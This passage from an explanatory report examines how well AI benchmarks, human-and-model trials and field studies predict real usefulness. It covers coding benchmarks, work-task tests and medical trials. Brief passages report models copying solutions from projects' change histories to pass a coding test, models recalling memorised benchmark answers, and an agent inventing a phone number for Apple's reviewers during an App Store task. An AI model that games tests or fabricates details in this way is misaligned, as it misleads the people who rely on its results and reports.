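Tests can also be too strict, which makes the score too low. When progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, the tests for one bug in pylint, a code checker, import a function called get_annotation, which the bug report doesn't mention. A model that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the task didn't describe. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

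This seems to conflict with METR's check, in which maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task in 27. But METR's sample was small and not random, and a patch that fails an unfair test can also be bad for other reasons. There are also too few unfair tests to fully explain METR's result. If its three projects have a typical share of them, they would account for only about 16 of the 24 points, even if all 82 tasks with unfair tests had a mergeable patch.

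If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But the best model in the study by Goel and colleagues scored 89.4%, so if it attempted all 500 tasks, it passed at least 29 of the 82. Some of the 82 may just be very hard, and a model might pass others by guessing a function name or having memorized it.

### Answers seen in training

OpenAI first found signs that its own models had memorized benchmark tasks, a problem known as contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task. All three could reproduce fixes or descriptions for at least some tasks. Google's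 Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

Such examples prove exposure, but they don't show how far it raises scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured this more directly by disguising the code. They renamed its parts (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered and rewrote sections without changing what the code does, and reworded the bug reports. Four models' pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise didn't lower pass rates on tasks that arose after the models' release, so the disguise itself probably doesn't make tasks harder.

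Part of that drop reflects useful knowledge rather than cheating. A model that knows Django's code well is more useful to someone who works on Django, though that knowledge doesn't help with a company's private code. Chen and colleagues also found evidence of leaked knowledge on more than 65% of tasks for each model, but this includes cases where a model only named the right file or function. Models recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18% of tasks.

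*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened for memorised tasks when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the suspect ones out of its headline scores. OpenAI dropped the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, where it had found less contamination.

The best pass rate on the replacement's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation. AI investigators overseen by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some tasks had overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. If about 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% gets at least ten points of its score from broken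 tasks. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### What a pass rate can still do

A pass rate can still rank models when the differences between them are large. METR's study provides a way to check this because it converts both the test results and the maintainers' decisions into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

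| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

Both the tests and the maintainers' decisions show a jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet and rank Claude Sonnet 4.5 first. But GPT-5 ranks second on the tests and ties for last on the maintainers' decisions. The time horizons are rough estimates because most of the benchmark's tasks are short and METR had to extrapolate. Even so, a lead of a few points on the tests is poor evidence that one model's code will need less reworking than another's.

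Goel and colleagues similarly found that, across 18 models, the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified had almost no correlation with how much of a model's code was necessary. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, models with higher pass rates tended to write more unnecessary code.

Model rankings change less between tests that grade similar things. Eight models ranked in nearly the same order on FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, although Cognition's SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. The gaps between their scores changed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 led Grok 4.7 by 7 points on version 1.1 and by 17 on version 2.0.

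Customers can't work out from a pass rate what share of a model's work will be usable as it stands. Subtracting a standard amount from every score, such as 24 points, wouldn't solve this, because METR's gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, and it would differ again for a newer model or a better harness. The gap also depends on what the user needs. The projects METR studied are mature and have strict standards, while someone writing a script for personal use may be happy with any code that runs.

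## Tests built from real work

Bug fixes are only a small part of the work people pay for. Benchmark scores should be a much better guide to usefulness if the tasks come from paid jobs across the economy and people judge the results as a client or manager would. Two benchmarks published in 2025 were built this way, and their first results seemed to contradict each other. On GDPval, the best model's work was at least as good as a professional's in nearly half of the comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system did acceptable work on one project in forty.

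### How the two tests choose and judge work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers picked the occupations with the highest total pay, leaving out any in which less than 60% of the work is digital. This gave them 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, the finished product and often some reference files.

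Other professionals from the same occupation score a model by comparing its work with the human version on 220 of the tasks, without being told which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The graders could sometimes guess which work was the model's, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work, including the brief, the input files and what the freelancer delivered. They excluded jobs that need contact with the client, teamwork or a long wait for results. The final set has 240 projects, which the freelancers priced at about $144,000 in total.

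Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's. They judge whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | Freelancers, mostly on Upwork |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
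| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Time per judgement | Over an hour | About 11 minutes |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus, an AI agent) |
| GPT-5 at launch | At least 39% | 1.7% |

### Why the launch results were so far apart

GPT-5 took both tests, so the gap doesn't come from comparing different models. The pass mark doesn't explain much of it either, because both tests require work about as good as a professional's.

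The main cause is probably the mix of tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. For their own test, they deliberately sampled more widely and included a lot of design, animation, architecture and audio. The few projects that AI systems completed were mostly ones that suited them, such as editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. On other projects, the failures were often basic. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and others drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%.

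Project length is a weaker explanation. On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that take people longer. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that later models did no worse on long Remote Labor Index projects than on short ones. The models could finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

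A failure also means something different on each test. Other experts re-rated a sample of GPT-5's losses on GDPval. They called 29% bad or catastrophic, preferred GPT-5's work in 23%, and found the rest acceptable but weaker than the human version. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, no more than about 18% of its work was unfit for use. The two launch results are compatible because a model like that could help many office workers in 2025 and still be unable to replace a freelance animator.

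Both tests are easier than real work in that the model gets everything it needs at the start. When OpenAI cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that even high scores wouldn't imply that AI can automate whole digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

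There is also no agreed way to sample "real work". In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake because AI's impact is so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. These fields seem a reasonable choice for a company deciding whether to pay for the most expensive model, but a poor one for estimating how much AI will help the average office.

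### From a win rate to hours saved

GDPval is unusual because it records the times needed to estimate usefulness. Its 220 tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes, and checking a model's work took 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes per task, 90 times faster than the professionals.

Most of that advantage disappears once a professional has to check the work and redo it when it falls short. At a 39% success rate, the earlier time-saving formula gives 0.39 × 404 − (109 + 4.5) ≈ 44 minutes saved per task, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as before. GPT-4o, with a success rate of 12.5%, would slow the professional down.

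By the same arithmetic, a model has to succeed on about 28% of these tasks before it saves any time. A model that always succeeded would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast, because she would still spend 109 minutes checking its work. Beyond a certain point, making a model's work easier to check may therefore help customers more than raising its score.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the saving by combining separate timings and didn't watch anyone do the job with a model's help. Their estimate leaves out the time spent writing the request and the damage from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of the re-rated losses. It also treats every loss as worthless, although about half were usable, so the true saving could be larger or smaller.

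### Scores in late 2026

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, with Claude Fable 5 achieving the higher score. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that comparisons published by Anthropic in November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. The launch score was therefore a poor forecast of what AI agents could do a year later.

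Part of the early rise came from better harnesses. The original tests allowed $30 of computing per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For later tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. It gave the models a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent that criticised each deliverable until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Without rerunning the 2025 models in this setup, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models themselves. This may matter little to customers, since the harnesses people use at work have improved too.

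The scores are also not precise to a tenth of a percentage point. With 240 projects, the difference between 21.3% and 20.8% is a single project, and chance alone gives Fable 5.2's score a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

The choice of judge matters even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it gave earlier models about the same average score as human evaluators did. But it passed far too many projects from newer models: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, and AI agents are still bad at that kind of work.

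The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it is better for comparing models than for estimating how much of their work is usable.

This is a problem for GDPval too, because expert grading is expensive. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that developers and others now commonly report GDPval-AA, a variant that uses a language model as the grader. Its results can't be compared directly with the 47.6% that human experts gave Claude Opus 4.1.

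Human evaluators need checking as well. On the Remote Labor Index they agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly every deliverable failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time. Now that some models pass 20% to 40% of projects, a similar rate would be much stronger evidence.

Epoch AI has applied the same idea to its own work, testing models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch tested those two models and four others, none met the standard it expects of employees. Both results can be true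 because models get credit for each requirement they meet, and a report that meets two thirds of the requirements may still be too poor for any manager to send out. Epoch is one small employer with its own standards, but most customers are in a similar position.

### Testing a model apart from its product

Most customers use a model through a product built around it, and *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two together. Its 94 tasks come from seven companies that use AI agents in their core business. The tasks keep the vague requests, unstated requirements and scattered documents that most benchmark makers remove. Grading varies by task and includes scoring sheets, reference answers, automated tests of user interfaces and language models as judges.

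The test covered 14 combinations of six models and four commercial products. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored highest, with 64.41 points out of 100. The same model scored only 53.45 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With only 94 tasks, chance could account for a few points of the difference, but probably not all 11.

Running Claude in an OpenAI product is unusual, and the gap might be smaller between products that both suit the model. Still, 11 points is more than many new models gain over their predecessors. As with SWE-bench Verified, a score from the developer's own product may not predict how well the model works for customers who run it in someone else's. A company can also make its product noticeably better or worse by changing only the harness, and a benchmark that holds the harness fixed won't measure that change.

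A small change in prompting can improve a model's work. On GDPval, a general prompt to check its work carefully, including by viewing its documents as images, raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. The prompt also eliminated stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of the PDFs GPT-5 made. A customer who saw those squares might well have concluded that the model was bad at office work, even though it could avoid them with a different prompt.

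AlphaEval's scores also varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. The fields averaged only about 16 tasks each, so the individual figures are rough, but the gap is wide enough that a human resources department has good reason to ignore the overall score.

### Open-world evaluations

Even AlphaEval runs its tasks in containers. Kapoor and colleagues argue for going further, with what they call open-world evaluations. Researchers give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting with live services, and closely study what it does. People may step in when the agent gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. In a benchmark, getting stuck there would count as a failure, which is one way benchmarks understate what models can do.

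For their own first attempt, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing the code was easier than the other steps, which included signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing Apple's review. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable intervention when it could not find some login details it had stored.

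The records of the attempt showed two things that a pass or fail would not have, and that someone deciding whether to use such an agent would want to know. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The attempt also cost roughly $1,000, of which 97.5% went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review and only about $25 on developing the app.

Others have tried larger projects. A researcher at Anthropic had Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop with real customers and real money. Other teams have had hundreds of agents write a web browser or had agents rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for websites. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed such projects and found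 that agents often stay on track through long programming tasks but still fail easily when they have to operate a computer by sight.

Realistic tests like these are expensive to repeat, so they give imprecise estimates of success rates. One success in one attempt only rules out success rates below about 5%, at 95% confidence. Estimating a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points would take about 96 attempts. At the costs above, that would be $96,000 for the app and nearly $2 million for the compiler, and Apple would have to review every app submitted. The app would be much cheaper to repeat if the agent checked on its review less often, but few tasks have such an easy saving.

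Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between attempts than two agents' results differ from each other. The attempts are also hard to reproduce, because the internet changes and a later agent may find an earlier agent's solution online. Often the only account comes from the people who ran the experiment. So these evaluations are useful for showing that something has become possible and for revealing obstacles that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but they are poor at predicting what an ordinary user will typically get, especially without expert help.

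### What a simulated company network leaves out

Some tasks are too dangerous to try in a real setting, so testers have to build an imitation. For hacking, they can use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence.

If a model broke into a simulated company's network on every attempt without human help, that would be strong evidence of what it can do under the test's conditions. It wouldn't show how often the model would succeed against a real company.

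The test could be easier than a real attack in several ways. The simulated network may have no defenders, whereas a real company may have staff who notice an intruder and respond. Testers may have switched off safeguards that might make the public version of the model refuse requests. A setup mistake could also give the model more initial access than the testers intended.

How much each difference matters depends on the use. A company that hires someone to test its own network may well give them some initial access and remove obstacles on purpose, so the simulation could be fairly realistic for that customer. The safeguards in the ordinary product could by themselves make the result irrelevant to a member of the public.

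### Do scores track real outcomes?

Researchers could settle how well benchmarks predict usefulness by comparing many models' scores with outcomes after release, such as how many people adopted each model, how much they spent on it or how many tasks they finished with it. Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real utility. That is plausible, but a correlation could easily look more impressive than it is.

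Time is the biggest confounder, because almost anything that has grown since 2022 would correlate with benchmark scores. If a developer's last four models scored 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on some benchmark while its users grew from 100 million to 200, 400 and 800 million, the correlation between scores and users would be 0.96. It would be just as high if every new user had come for a free app and never noticed the difference between the models.

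Comparing models from the same few months avoids this, but the differences between their scores are often small. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and the two models tied on Epoch's own work tasks. Fable 5.2 later led GPT-6 Astra on the index by about 174 to 169, with overlapping margins of error, but scored twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index. A small lead on a general index can therefore accompany either no difference or a large difference on work tasks. These comparisons also only relate one test to another, not to usefulness after release.

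Adoption also depends on access. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If Mythos has far fewer users, that won't be because it is less capable.

Spending is also hard to interpret. Kan and colleagues observe that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, so a customer may sensibly choose a weaker model that is good enough. A price cut can increase use while reducing spending. High scores may also attract customers even if they are a poor guide to how well the model does the customers' own work.

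Data on real markets have similar limits. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. These findings are a reason not to read an automation rate of 41.3% as a forecast that 41.3% of freelance work will disappear. But clients with bigger projects may simply be more likely to want AI, and market-wide changes can't show whether a higher-scoring model serves clients better than a lower-scoring one.

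Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products, and 63% had little confidence that a model update improves their product, even though such companies are best placed to find out. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging an update, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task.

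## Trials and field studies of people working with models

To find out whether a model helps the people who use it, we have to compare what a person achieves with the model to what the same person would have achieved without it. Adoption figures, spending figures and benchmarks that test the model on its own don't provide this comparison. A model that gets 90% of questions right is little help to someone who would have got 90% right anyway, and no help to someone who ignores its answers.

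Call a person's result with the model Y(1) and the result without it Y(0). The model's effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both for the same person doing the same task for the first time. Comparing people who chose to use the model with people who didn't gives

average effect on users + (users' average Y(0) − non-users' average Y(0))

The part in brackets does not depend on the model, and it can be large. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where early adopters of AI tools had already been producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues. A simple comparison of users and non-users there would have made even a useless tool look impressive.

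Random assignment makes the bracketed term zero on average. If a coin flip decides who gets the model, the two groups would have done about equally well without it, so any difference beyond chance comes from the model. That difference already includes the time people spend instructing the model and checking its work, which had to be estimated separately for the time-saving condition.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

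*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran with 16 open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

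AI increased the developers' time on tasks by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Outside experts' forecasts were no better. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted time savings of 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could estimate time reasonably well in general but were wrong about how AI would affect it. This is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time a model saves them.

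Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' excessive optimism about AI and their familiarity with their own code. Someone who knows a project well can often fix a bug quickly by hand, but would have to explain a lot of unwritten context to a model. The trial was too small to show how much each cause contributed.

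Earlier trials had found that AI made developers faster, by 21% in one trial and 56% in another, but they used artificial tasks. In the 56% trial, developers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass automated tests they could see. This task resembles a benchmark question, and models have probably been trained on many similar programs.

### When developers won't work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

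METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. With AI, three of them take six minutes each and the other seven still take an hour, so AI saves 162 of the 600 minutes, or 27%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

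Lower pay may also have discouraged some developers from joining, since METR had cut it from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, one didn't finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another and found it hard to say how long each had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but bases this mainly on conversations with them.

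The trial is hard to redesign without creating a new problem. If METR assigned each developer to work either with or without AI on every task, developers couldn't pick and choose tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Fixed tasks would also prevent them from choosing, but would make the trial less realistic. METR is also considering shorter, better-paid experiments, in which developers might tolerate working without AI for a while.

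METR's trials compare what developers can do with AI to what they can do without it today. Mondal and Bhardwaj warn that such a comparison would overstate AI's benefit if developers' unaided skills had faded.

### A company that doubled its output

Field studies avoid the refusal problem by observing people at their normal work, but they lack random assignment. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so conditions were about as favorable as they could be.

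The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. By this method, AI use multiplied output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time. Some of it may also be due to AI, for instance from automatic code reviewers, but the data can't show how much.

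Even the 1.46 is uncertain. Most of it comes from developers' output rising as they used AI more, and productive developers may simply use AI more. Two stricter methods estimate the average gain from adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute too much of the rise in early 2026 to the passage of time rather than to AI.

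The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that quality held up, because people only reverse a change when they notice a fault, and they were reading less of the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, yet the load on each reviewer doubled. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which doesn't reflect any of these changes.

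### From code to finished software

A developer's customers care about finished software more than about pull requests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI from one to the other, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They then compared how the two developers' activity changed. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended:

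| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they were starting a busy project, which would make the estimates too high. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. But even if all the estimates are somewhat too high, that would not easily explain why they fall so steeply from the top of the table to the bottom.

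Their explanation is that people still have to do some of the work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release, and that more code is a poor substitute for this work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that code can't replace human effort at all. A simplified version of their model with a single stage and equal weights is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

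where X is the code that reaches this stage, H is human effort and Y is the output. All three start at 1. If AI doubles X while H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. If AI makes X infinite, Y rises by only 26%. At that point a better coding model is worth almost nothing unless it also reduces the work of reviewing and releasing. Demirer gives similar advice in an article from MIT Sloan, which is to look for the places where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

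Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has broadly risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hasn't risen in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data don't cover software that companies write for their own use, which people don't need to find in a marketplace.

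These results are compatible with METR's slowdown. METR timed experienced people on old, complicated projects, and He and colleagues found the smallest gains in older code repositories. Adopting AI raised output there by 12%, which could be due to chance, compared with 44% in repositories created since 2022. The tools had also improved by 2026. The studies also used different measures. METR's times included responding to reviewers' comments, while a count of pull requests leaves out the reviewers' own time. A developer can therefore write code much faster while the company ships only a little more software. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified test code writing, and the maintainers' rejections of test-passing patches suggest that much of the remaining work comes after the code is written.

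### Doctors with and without GPT-4

In medicine, researchers have tested the model alone and people using it on the same cases, which makes the gap between the two easier to see. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with GPT-4 and their usual resources, or with the usual resources alone. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorised them. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing which group they came from, giving credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and sensible next steps.

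Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 on its own had a median score of 92%, and its estimated advantage over doctors without it was 16 percentage points. Doctors would have gained far more by copying its answers than by using it as they saw fit.

The interval around the 16-point difference is wide, from 2 to 30, and the comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The researchers had refined its prompt over several rounds, whereas only 8 of the 50 doctors used such models every week. Human clinicians had also already examined the patients and summarised the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's job. But these advantages don't explain why the doctors gained so little, since they had the same summaries and the same model.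 Poor prompting and a reluctance to give up a first impression are both plausible reasons, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the trial tested neither.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) changed how doctors and the model worked together. The study gave 70 doctors a customised version of GPT-4 and used the same kind of cases and scoring. The doctors pasted in the whole case instead of writing their own questions. In one group, the model gave its opinion first. In the other, the doctors wrote down their own answers, and the model then gave its view and listed where it agreed and disagreed with theirs.

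Doctors scored 85% when the model answered first and 82% when it answered second, compared with 75% without it. The 75% is the second group's score before seeing the model's answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case. This doesn't affect the group in which the model answered first, which did at least as well. The second group's initial answers might have been a little careless, though, because the doctors knew that help was coming.

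The improvement of 7 to 10 points, compared with 2 in the earlier trial, suggests that workflow can matter a great deal even when the model is much the same. Everett and colleagues introduced the pasting, the structured comparison and a live demonstration together, so it is less clear which change helped. The doctors still didn't outscore the model alone, which got 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section.

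The kind of task and the user's skill matter too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients instead of diagnosing them. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a much larger gain in a trial with 68 students, who made the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a model and 32.4% without one. The students had more to gain than experienced doctors, and presumably knew enough to give the model the relevant facts.

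### Members of the public

People without medical training had much more trouble. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to imagine having it at home. They had to name conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever method they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

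The models were very good at naming a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the full description. Most of that advantage disappeared in two steps:

| | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model with the full description | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because people gave the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the person supplied more later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

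The second drop was larger. People often left the right condition out of their answers even when the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People's final answers were only slightly better than a random choice from those suggestions, with 38.7% of the conditions in them correct.

The people who used no model did better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of those who used one. About 43% of each group chose correctly what to do next. The models did less well on this question even on their own, at 56.3%. The participants were only imagining their symptoms, and someone with a real severe headache might describe it more fully and take the answer more seriously. This can't easily explain why the control group did better, because its members were imagining their symptoms too.

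### Would simulated patients have revealed the problem?

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with models playing the patients, which is faster and cheaper than recruiting over a thousand people. The simulated users did better than the real people and varied less, and their results for each scenario correlated only weakly with the human results. Scores on medical licensing exam questions predicted the human results no better. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the exam questions on a topic right, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer.

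A strong relationship between the simulated patients' results and the human results would probably have been visible despite chance variation. Each combination of model and scenario had about 60 human answers, which gives a standard error of around six percentage points, and the human results differed between scenarios by much more than that. The exam comparison is less certain, because Bean and colleagues had only 236 relevant questions for ten scenarios, or about 24 each.

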